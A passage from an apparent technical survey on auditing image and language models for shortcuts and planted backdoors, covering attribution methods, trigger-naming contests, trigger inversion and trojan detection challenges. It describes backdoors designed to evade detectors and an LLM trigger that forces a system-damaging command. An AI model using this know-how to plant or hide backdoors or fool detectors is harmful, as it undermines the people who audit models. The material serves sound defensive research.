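The last method, influence functions, ranks training images by their effect on the network's answer for one test image. When the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had one too. An auditor who did not suspect the tag would have no reason to test a tagged image.

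In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the others no warning. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, with warning | Shortcut, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
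| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores without a warning rated the shortcut classifier at the neutral midpoint, one point below the normal classifier. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut classifier.

### How far the results apply to internal features

The 2020 results and most of the 2022 results are about pixel attributions. Only the TCAV results are about internal features, and neither study tested a ranked list like the one a targeted audit produces.

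The absent-signal problem applies fully to the targeted audit, because the tag feature is inactive on X-rays without a tag and drops off the shortlist. If some of the examples contain the tag, the audit has an advantage over TCAV, because the tag feature can reach the shortlist even if no one suspected the tag beforehand. The difficulty with blur probably applies too, since auditors use heatmaps to name features and a heatmap cannot show that a region is blurred.

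The false alarms apply less directly here, because a last-layer ranking largely excludes signals that the network detects but ignores. But an auditor who uses a heatmap to name a shortlisted feature could still mistake a conspicuous object for what the feature responds to.

### Conspicuous signals that carry no information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied what causes such false alarms. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it was unrelated to the label. The third had no watermarks.

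The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their ROC-AUC was 0.92 on photographs with the same 80–20 split, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the heatmaps for these networks should give the watermark much more importance than those for the other networks.

The five attribution methods gave the watermark only slightly more importance in networks trained with an informative watermark than in networks trained on the even split. With every method, the watermarked area got about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or evenly split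 in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced a similar pattern.

The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance. Some of this importance may be genuine, because their ROC-AUC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half the photographs had a watermark. That effect does not explain the similar results for the networks trained on the even split, which performed about equally well with and without watermarks.

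The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values. The pictures and the accuracy of the networks stayed essentially the same. Yet two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of network. These methods responded partly to the size of the numbers that encode the picture.

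A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave more importance to the lightness channel when images were brighter, whether or not brightness had been a clue to the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, gave more importance to both darkened and brightened images, but only when brightness had been a clue.

The results are strong evidence against treating a highlighted object as a shortcut without further tests. They do not directly test a class-conditional audit, because Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution and did not target it at one class. The experiments also used only convolutional networks and each method's default settings. An auditor can still borrow the design by training a reference model on data where the suspected signal is equally common in every class, then checking whether the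 feature scores higher in the model under audit than in the reference model.

### Planted shortcuts and internal features

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) came closer to a targeted audit. They planted a shortcut in only one class of each dataset: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in skin cancer images, a timestamp in pictures of the gut, extra brightness in chest X-rays, and static noise in heart recordings. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction and looked for unusual patterns, both by grouping neurons that the network used similarly and by grouping images that it handled similarly.

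Pahde and colleagues detected all four signals, but no single method revealed them all. The brightness signal was not clearly visible in the groups of neurons but was easy to see in the groups of images. The timestamp and the static noise did not clearly stand out as unusual among the neurons. The researchers explain that a signal that dominates a class can look like normal behaviour, so they recommend examining typical patterns as well. Because they knew what they had planted, the study shows that the evidence could be found, but not that an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised it.

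The strongest test with sparse autoencoder features comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the study in which an AI model judges the features of a collapsed-lung detector. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. The researchers made the drain a shortcut by selecting 576 training X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so that the drain predicted the label perfectly. They did not edit any images.

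The researchers started with an SAE with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. The AI model, which had no labels for drains, scored 38 of these at least 8 out of 10 for being spurious. Those 38 included features for drains, the leads of heart monitors and text at the edge of the image. The researchers used them to define a small set of directions in the activations. This set contained almost all of the drain direction calculated separately from true drain labels, with an overlap of 0.98 out of 1.

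They then trained a classifier on the same biased X-rays with a penalty for relying on those directions. They measured its accuracy on the worst of the four groups formed by combining lung condition and drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Several versions with the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result. Each group had only 25 test X-rays, so small differences between the versions mean little.

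This is good evidence that SAE features can expose a planted shortcut and help to remove it. But the test was easier than a real audit in three respects:

- The researchers selected features by how well they separated the classes, not by attribution. A drain feature was almost certain to make the list, because the drain separated the classes perfectly. A bird feeder that appears in 15% of hummingbird photographs might not.
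- The AI model's instructions mentioned medical equipment, so the shortcut was not fully unknown.
- The researchers used drain labels to choose the settings of the penalty.

The study also planted only one shortcut and did not establish how many of the other features judged spurious had influenced the classifier, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

A planted test can be faulty. The benchmark suite SAEBench includes a planted test in which a classifier learns a biased association, for example from data where all the doctors are men. The score is the amount of bias that disappears after ablating the SAE features most associated with gender. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applied a version of this test to artificial activations whose true features were known. A perfect SAE, built from those true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained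 ones. When the test ablated 500 features instead of the usual ten, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64 between the score and one measure of true quality. Chanin advises against using the test. Designers of planted tests should first run them on a method that is certain to succeed and on one that is certain to fail.

### Calibrating an audit

An auditor can estimate the audit's detection rate by planting shortcuts in networks and counting how many a blind audit finds. One person trains a set of networks, some with a planted shortcut and some without, and uses the spurious score to confirm that the networks learned the planted shortcuts. A second person audits them all without knowing which is which, using the same examples, attribution method and number of features as in the real audit. They agree beforehand on what counts as finding a shortcut, such as naming the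 planted signal and the class it affects.

Finding every planted shortcut does not prove a detection rate of 100%. If the true rate is p and the networks are independent, the chance of finding all n shortcuts is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 shortcuts found out of 20, this gives 0.86. A method that finds only 86% of such shortcuts would still have a 1 in 20 chance of finding all 20.

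| Planted shortcuts, all found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One miss in 20 lowers the bound from 86% to 78%. The calculation holds only if the networks are separate, because 20 photographs of the same tag in one network count as a single planted shortcut.

The bound lets an auditor calculate how much a clean result lowers the chance that a network has a shortcut of the planted kind. Suppose the auditor initially puts that chance at 30%. If the audit detects 86% of such shortcuts and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. With a detection rate of 55%, the chance falls only to about 16%.

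Auditing networks without a planted shortcut measures the false-alarm rate. If the auditor reports no problems in 20 such networks, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 14%. These networks can still have natural shortcuts, so the auditor should test any unexpected finding by ablation before counting it as a false alarm.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measured both missed detections and false alarms for a check that looks for spurious criteria in judgements of quality. The check caught both planted cases and flagged none of 112 genuine criteria, so the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 2.6%. With only two planted cases, however, the lower bound on its detection rate is just 22%. The check's statistical tests also flagged only 6 of 68 known spurious criteria from existing records, and the other 62 were left for a later blind review. The planted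 cases were evidently easier for the tests to detect than most of the recorded ones.

A detection rate measured on planted shortcuts applies only to similar shortcuts. An auditor who has planted only visible tags has no detection rate for blur, weaker dependence on a shortcut, or signals that appear in few of the examples. Measuring each of those rates requires its own set of networks.

How well an audit detects a planted habit can depend on how the habit was trained into the network. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to identify the habit.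 It succeeded 41.1% of the time on the original models but only 16.3% on models that had picked up the habit by training on the originals' answers. SAE features gave little usable signal. An auditor who calibrated on the original models would have overestimated the detection rate for the others by a factor of 2.5.

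## Contests to name the trigger when the target class is known

Sometimes an auditor knows which class a backdoor makes a network output and only has to name the trigger. Casper and colleagues turned this task into a benchmark in 2023, using the ImageNet classifier in which a smiley emoji forces the label "bullfrog". A public contest in 2024 added four more triggers, which the organisers kept secret.

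The classifier is a ResNet-50 with twelve published backdoors of three types:

| Type | Triggers, with the class each one forces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star (orangutan), strawberry (goose) | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar (vizsla, a dog breed), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans (ruler), wood grain (capuchin monkey) | 82–100% |
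| Natural feature | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (cellphone), donut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

A patch is a small picture pasted into a photograph. The researchers blurred its edges so that the network could not learn to detect a sharp border instead. A style trigger redraws the whole photograph in the manner of another image. For the natural features, the researchers found training photographs that already contained the feature, such as a fork, and changed only the labels. Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one source class. The green star, for example, makes the network classify wallets as orangutans. To make the star work only on wallets, the researchers also put it on pictures from other classes and left those labels correct.

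### Recognising a trigger from synthetic pictures

Casper and colleagues compared nine methods of feature synthesis, which construct pictures that push the network towards the target class. With each method, they made 100 pictures per trigger and kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. They showed each method's pictures to a separate group of 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods.

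Four of the methods are forms of feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron is as active as possible. They differ in which neurons they activate (the output neuron for the class, or neurons inside the network) and in how they encode the image (Fourier or CPPN). Two others, adversarial patches and TABOR, optimise a pattern that makes the network predict the target class when added to photographs. The robust feature-level adversary (RFLA) methods use an image generator to make such patches look more like real things. RFLA-Perturb adjusts the generator's activations for one patch at a time, while RFLA-Gen retrains the generator to produce many. SNAFUE starts from synthetic patches and searches for real image patches that the network represents similarly.

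The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
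| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method reached 47%. Showing people all nine sets of pictures reached 49%, the rate contestants later had to beat, but the difference is well within sampling error. Results for individual triggers varied far more. With RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people recognised the fork, but with RFLA-Gen only 1% did. That is so far below chance that the pictures must have led people towards a wrong answer.

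The inner-neuron methods are the closest of the nine to a class-conditional audit. The researchers ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target logit most on average. Doubling neuron j's activation adds exactly rⱼwⱼ to the logit, so this is the attribution score Singla and Feizi used, computed on different photographs. Pictures of the selected neurons gave 12% in the first case, which is no better than chance, and 24% in the second, well below the 37% for the output neuron.

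Casper and colleagues suggest two causes: the network probably recognises a trigger through several neurons, and many of the ten neurons have little to do with it. The choice of photographs may be a third cause, since a neuron that detects the smiley emoji is inactive on ordinary validation images. Ranking the neurons again on images with the trigger would show how much each cause contributes.

### Finding a trigger that is already in the picture

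In a separate test, Casper and colleagues gave 16 pixel-attribution methods photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each method's heatmap correlated with the true position of the patch across 100 images, in the ResNet-50 and in a second network with the same backdoors. The baseline was a simple edge detector.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Five other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not. The measure is strict, since a heatmap that marked only the emoji's eyes would lose points for missing the rest of the face. Even so, an auditor with a triggered photograph would often have learned as much from its outlines as from the heatmap.

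### The 2024 contest

The contest ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes two tasks. In the first, contestants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve published triggers, and the organisers repeated the eight-option survey. In the second, contestants had to name the four secret triggers, all natural features, using any method and one guess for each.

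Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, present four featured entries to the first task. The winner, RFLA-Gen2, was the only entry to beat the 49% record. The runner-up, Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), averaged about 45%. That average comes from the rates for individual triggers in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors. TextCAVs came third and prototype generation fourth.

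The contestants could see the answers to the first task while they developed their methods, so the secret triggers are the fairer test. These are the guesses:

| Entry | Lawn mower: spoon | Drum: carrot | Coho salmon: chair | Punching bag: potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
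| Prototype generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

Each column heading gives the target class followed by the true trigger, and wrong guesses are in italics. Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right, which is impressive because contestants had no list of options and the triggers were fairly weak, with attack success rates between 17.6% and 40.0%. But four triggers are very few. By the formula for planted shortcuts, finding all four gives a 95% lower bound of only 47% on the detection rate. Even that is generous, because all four triggers were in one network and the two perfect scores were the best of five.

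### How ordinary features hide the trigger

Some wrong guesses are related to the target class. A barrel is shaped like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. A search for whatever raises the "drum" score will find drum-like things as well as carrots.

Tagade and Rumbelow used prototype generation, which starts from scratch and adjusts the pixels of an image to activate the output neuron. At first they maximised the class logit directly, but found that this tended to obscure subtler features, such as triggers, in favour of the stronger ones that the network had learned from ordinary photographs. This objective doesn't reward variety, so if frog skin raises the "bullfrog" logit fastest, the optimiser can fill the image with frog skin and never add an emoji trigger.

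Tagade and Rumbelow therefore replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their size. They also added a reward for diversity among the images, but ordinary features still dominated many of the results. The researchers expect that capturing triggers reliably would take larger batches of images and careful tuning of the diversity reward, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

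FEUD addresses the problem by penalising resemblance to the target class. It optimises a patch that makes the network predict that class, has a captioning tool describe the patch, and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw it as a more realistic picture that fits the caption. For the penalty, Moore and Shriver, who developed FEUD with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, took five pictures of each target class's typical features from the public collection that accompanies *Salient Imagenet*. In effect, they used the results of a class-conditional audit to choose which features to exclude.

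RFLA-Gen2 also penalises patches that look like the target class and compares the backdoored network's mistakes with those of a clean network. After someone plants a carrot trigger for "drum", the network may start to confuse drums with classes that look like carrots, even though carrots look nothing like drums. The method checks whether the network assigns a candidate trigger to one of these newly confused classes. Casper, Yun and colleagues do not test how much this comparison contributed to the entry's success.

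### TextCAVs

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) is the entry most like a class-conditional audit, because it produces a ranked list for one class, though the list contains words instead of neurons. It adapts TCAV, a method from Kim and colleagues that needs a set of example pictures for every concept, by replacing the pictures with text.

The first step is to translate words into the network's activations. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the word "carrot" and a photograph of a carrot get similar lists of numbers. The network under audit cannot read text, but both models can process photographs. Nicolson and colleagues run the same photographs through both and train two linear maps: h, from CLIP's numbers to the network's last-layer activations, and g, in the other direction. For a photograph that CLIP represents as c and the network as a, training reduces

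‖h(c) − a‖² + ‖g(a) − c‖²

The network has no activations for a word, so this formula cannot be used on text. The researchers add a round-trip penalty instead. If t is CLIP's representation of a word, translating it into the network's activations and back should return t, so training also reduces

‖g(h(t)) − t‖

with similar terms for photographs.

The second step is to score each word. Its concept vector is v = h(t), and the class's sensitivity to it is the same slope that TCAV uses. At the last hidden layer, the gradient is just the list of output weights w for the class:

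S = w · v

This requires no photographs, and once h exists, testing a word takes almost no computation. Because the score uses only weights, it can detect a dormant feature such as the yellow sticker in the heron example, but some highly ranked words may describe features that never affect the network's output on a real photograph.

The third step is to compare the result with a clean reference model. The list needs this because ordinary concepts fill the top of it. When Nicolson and colleagues applied TextCAVs to a standard ResNet-50, the ten highest concepts for "bullfrog" were all frogs, toads and turtles, and those for "bucket" included a laundry basket and a watering can. In a backdoored network, the trigger has to compete with words like these. For the contest, Nicolson ranked words by the difference

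D = S(backdoored) − S(clean)

where the clean model was a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet. Suppose, for illustration, that "drumstick" scores 9 for the class "drum" in both networks, while "carrot" scores 5 in the backdoored network and −1 in the clean one. Ranked by S, the drumstick comes first. Ranked by D, the drumstick scores 0 and the carrot 6. The subtraction also removes translation errors, as long as they affect both networks equally.

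An auditor without a clean model can delete the words that belong to the class from the list. That works when the trigger is a carrot or a drum, but it would work less well for a natural shortcut, since someone might well delete "reeds" from a list for herons. Comparison with a reference model can also miss natural shortcuts. If both networks rely on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, the feeder's scores cancel. Ranking by the difference therefore suits planted backdoors better than shortcuts that any network would learn from the same photographs.

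The contest also made it easy to get a good reference model. The organisers had made the backdoored classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 for only two passes through the training images, so a public ImageNet model was probably close to it apart from the backdoor. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin may have no comparable reference, and then D will include every harmless difference in training.

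The quality of the word list matters too. Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class and filtered out duplicates. If a trigger is missing from such a list, the auditor can find it only by thinking of it, though trying a new word takes seconds.

### A planted shortcut in chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They removed patients from the training data if they had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that every remaining patient with atelectasis had one. They trained one network on these data and another on the full data, and used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports for each network.

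| Atelectasis | Full data | Biased data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Top 50 sentences related to the condition | 28 | 2 |
| ROC-AUC on ordinary test images | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The shortcut is obvious from the second list alone and would be much harder to see from the ROC-AUC. The researchers labelled the sentences themselves, but their judgement is unlikely to account for much of the difference between 13 and 44.

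The 13 device sentences for the ordinary network are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons for unexpected entries, but could not tell which applied: the network really uses the feature, the translation from CLIP is imperfect, or the gradients are noisy. An auditor who reported all 13 as evidence of a shortcut might be wrong, so entries on the list need the same ablation and editing tests as any other finding.

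### Why style triggers stayed hard

FEUD's results show how uneven success was across the types. The table gives its slightly shortened captions for six of the twelve triggers, with the recognition rates that Reese and colleagues report.

| Trigger | Target class | FEUD's caption | Recognised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish (patch) | Albatross | A clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Sandwich (natural feature) | Cellphone | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
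| Apple (natural feature) | Bucket | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Jaguar (style) | Vizsla | A dog standing in grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin (style) | Ice cream | A plate of food with a banana | 5% |
| Wood grain (style) | Capuchin monkey | Birds sitting on a tree branch | 5% |

On the four style triggers, FEUD averaged 12.5%, the same as guessing. The caption for the jaguar trigger describes a dog, and the target class is a breed of dog, so the search apparently recovered the class instead of the trigger, despite the penalty. The caption is also clear, and an auditor could not tell from reading it that it is wrong.

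How reliably a trigger works is a poor guide to how easy it is to name. The style backdoors succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered images and the published natural features on only 31% to 43%, yet with the better methods people recognised the natural features most often. Styles are probably harder to name partly because they change the whole picture, while FEUD and several other methods optimise a small patch. TABOR, which the researchers adapted to alter the whole image for style triggers, did best on them in the 2023 benchmark, but reached only 27%.

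Casper, Yun and colleagues leave open whether the methods failed to recover the styles or the survey participants could not recognise them. Showing participants photographs redrawn in the true style would help settle this. If they could not match these photographs to "elephant skin" either, a better synthesis method would not raise the score.

### What the contestants already knew

The contest gave its entrants a good deal of information that an auditor would normally lack:

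| Given in the contest | What an auditor would otherwise have to do |
|---|---|
| The network has backdoors | Decide whether there is anything to find |
| The target class | Search 1,000 classes |
| A person can recognise the trigger | Allow for triggers with no name, such as faint noise |
| The secret triggers are natural features | Consider patches and styles as well |
| Twelve solved examples in the same network | Choose settings without feedback |
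| Eight options for the survey participants | Name the trigger without suggestions |

*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* also reported that combining methods had worked best so far and that style triggers had been the hardest. In the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues say that planting a backdoor tends to create a strong link between trigger and output, so real faults may be much harder to find.

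The first item in the table matters most for a real audit. Every class the contestants examined had a trigger, so the contest could not measure false alarms. A search for patterns that force a class will often succeed on a clean network too. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a search for such patterns in ten clean and ten backdoored face-recognition networks. At a threshold that caught nearly all the backdoored networks, the search also flagged half of the clean ones. The researchers regard the patterns found in clean networks as accidental backdoors. These may be worth fixing, but they are not evidence that anyone tampered with the network. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) likewise criticise current trigger-reconstruction methods for offering no assurance that the result is the real trigger.

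If the trigger is an everyday object, the auditor can check a guess by collecting photographs of the object and counting how often the network gives the target label. The spoon backdoor works on 24.2% of images, so the chance of at least one "lawn mower" among 20 photographs with spoons is 1 − 0.758²⁰, or 99.6%. For the chair, the weakest of the four secret triggers at 17.6%, the chance is still about 98%. If a clean network is available, the auditor should run the same photographs through it for comparison, because even a network without a backdoor might label a few barrels "drum", though it should not do so for carrots.

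## Scanning every class when the target is unknown

An auditor who downloads a network from a stranger usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or which class the backdoor would force. The usual approach is to treat each class in turn as the possible target, compute a score for it, and flag any class whose score is far from the rest. This assumes an attacker has tampered with only a few classes, so the others show what is normal for that network.

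Attribution scores work poorly in this loop because the auditor has only clean images, on which a dormant trigger feature scores close to zero. Scanning methods instead use gradients or a search over inputs to find what could raise a class's score.

### Scoring the explanation map of each class

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, use gradients. For each class, they compute how much each pixel of a clean image could raise the logit, and draw the result as a heatmap. In a backdoored network, the heatmap for the target class tends to highlight the place where the trigger would go, whatever the picture shows. They reduce each class's heatmaps to three numbers:

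- The total of all the values in the map, which is low if the map highlights only a small area.
- The response to an edge filter, which is low if the highlighted pixels form a smooth patch.
- A count of the pixels where the maps for different images disagree, which is low if the same area lights up every time.

The score for the class is a weighted sum of the three, and a low score is suspicious. The method does not rank neurons, despite its name. It also works only if the path from the trigger to the output is at least partly active on clean images, because in most image classifiers a neuron that is fully off passes no gradient back to the pixels.

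Huang and colleagues use a rule based on medians to decide which scores are low enough to flag. Suppose a network has ten classes with scores of 50, 52, 49, 51, 48, 50, 53, 47, 50 and 20.

1. The median score is 50.
2. The distances from the median are 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 0, 3, 3, 0 and 30. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1.5.
3. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by the MAD. For the last class, this is 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20.
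4. The auditor flags a class if its score is below the median and its index is above 2.

Only the last class is flagged. One extreme score distorts a mean but hardly moves a median. These scores have a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 9.2, so the last class is only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

The class that scored 47 has an index of exactly 2 and narrowly avoids being flagged, which suggests that the threshold is loose. If the scores of ordinary classes follow a bell curve, about 9% of them fall more than 2 MADs below the median and would be flagged. Statisticians often multiply the MAD by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. With that scaling, the last class has an index of 13.5, and about 2.3% of ordinary classes would be flagged.

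### Searching for a trigger for each class

Trigger inversion searches for the smallest change to the input that forces a given class. For an image classifier, the search adjusts a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern p to put there. For class y, it minimises

L(f(x(1 − m) + pm), y) + λ‖m‖₁

averaged over many clean images x. L is small when the network f outputs y, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The size of the final mask is the score for the class. In a clean network, it usually takes a large change to turn any picture into a stop sign. If stop sign is the target of a backdoor, a small patch is enough, so its mask stands out as unusually small.

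Huang and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, on 20 backdoored networks that recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. All 20 had the same true target class, but their triggers varied in pattern, position and size.

| Classes flagged | NeuronInspect | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true target | 20 | 11 |
| The true target and another class | 0 | 2 |
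| Only wrong classes | 0 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 5 |

Neural Cleanse failed to single out the target in all eight networks with triggers of 12 by 12 pixels or more. This is a natural weakness of a score based on mask size, since a large trigger needs a large mask. Neural Cleanse also took 557 seconds per network, compared with 54 for NeuronInspect.

The evidence for NeuronInspect is weaker than a score of 20 out of 20 suggests. The researchers weighted the three numbers differently on their two datasets, and the method depended on combining them. In one network, the first two numbers each missed the target when used alone, while the third flagged it along with two classes that were not targets. The researchers also report only one clean network per dataset. The method flagged neither, but with two networks the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 78%.

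Trigger inversion takes longer as the number of classes grows, because each class needs its own search. If a trigger may work on only one source class, the auditor has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 999,000 pairs for a model with 1,000 classes. Much of the work on this problem came from TrojAI, the US government programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. One of its teams developed K-Arm, which works on one class at a time and prioritises those whose triggers are small or shrinking fast. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two methods that search every class in full. K-Arm also returns occasionally to less promising classes, because the true target may be among them. In one backdoored network, the true target's trigger was still larger than many others after several rounds of searching.

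### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

A public contest in 2022 tested how well scanning works when the backdoors are designed to be hard to find. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe how the organisers trained thousands of small image classifiers. They made the backdoored ones by fine-tuning clean networks, with a penalty that kept the result similar to a clean network. They also trained each backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger. These are the best results on the four detection and analysis tasks:

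| Task | Best entry | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones (ROC-AUC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target class (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger in the image (overlap with the true area) | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Final round: detect backdoors made by another contestant (ROC-AUC) | 1.00 | 0.603 |

Scanning every class is meant to solve the second task. The networks had between 10 and 100 classes, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, while the best entry was nearly always right. But every network in this task had a backdoor, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from this result. Locating the trigger was much harder. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true triggers share divided by the total area they cover, so the best entry's 28.4% means it often found roughly the right place but not the right shape.

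Many contestants used trigger inversion, but the Exness team, which won the first task, relied largely on the weights. The team computed simple summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained a regression model to separate backdoored from clean networks. This method avoided searching for a trigger but required labelled networks, of which the organisers supplied about 1,000. The backdoored ones were all made with the same procedure, so the regression model may have learned the marks of that procedure instead of something common to all backdoors. An auditor with one downloaded model seldom has a labelled collection like this.

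In the final round of the contest, contestants first built 200 backdoored networks that had to fool three existing detectors. The best three teams reduced the highest ROC-AUC among the detectors to between 0.49 and 0.54, about chance level. The organisers then used one of these methods to make 500 backdoored networks and mixed them with 500 clean ones. On this set, three existing detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while two teams with new detectors scored 1.00. Only one of the three existing detectors was among those the contestants had to fool. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors does not guarantee evading new ones. For an auditor, a clean result from an existing detector may also be very weak evidence if the attacker had access to that detector.

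### Unintended triggers in the 2023 language-model edition

The backdoor track of the 2023 edition gave contestants a language model and told them what the backdoors would make it write. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target texts, as Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. One trigger was an innocent sentence about investing in a technology company, and its target was a command that would damage a computer's settings. Contestants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. A second track, listed in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), was about getting a safety-trained model to misbehave and did not involve planted triggers.

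The score had two parts. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model was given a contestant's trigger. The second, called recall, measured how closely the contestants' triggers matched the wording of the planted ones.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their prompts produced every target text when they ran them on their own system. In the official results, the prompts scored 97% and 98% on this measure for the two model sizes. But no team scored more than 17% on recall of the planted triggers, and random inputs scored about 14% to 16% because their wording overlapped with the triggers by chance. The contestants had found other prompts that forced the same outputs, and could not tell these unintended triggers from the planted ones.

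The search method explains part of this. Straznickas and colleagues replaced a prompt's tokens one by one to make the target text more probable. When they started the search from a planted trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about a third of the time. Otherwise, it moved to a different prompt that made the target text even more probable. A search that often leaves the trigger when it starts there is unlikely to find it from a random start.

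Straznickas and colleagues also found that starting from a known trigger for one target made it much faster to find a prompt for a different target, sometimes in one to three steps. This may mean that the backdoors shared some internal mechanism, but they did not identify it. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and Straznickas and colleagues say this training also frustrated their attempts to work out what had changed inside the models.

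A prompt that forces a suspicious output is therefore not evidence that someone planted that output. The auditor could run the same search on a clean reference model, which the contestants had, and compare how easily each model produces the text. The contest scored only prompts for the backdoored model, so its results don't show how well this comparison would work.

### Detection results from TrojAI

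TrojAI tested detectors in a series of rounds between 2020 and 2024, on models for images, text, games and computer security. Teams submitted software that gave each unseen model a probability of having a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, particularly as the models grew larger. They list results for 17 rounds, and the best ROC-AUC was at least 0.91 in 15 of them. The exceptions were a 2022 image round, at 0.86, and a round on models that classify network traffic, at 0.71.

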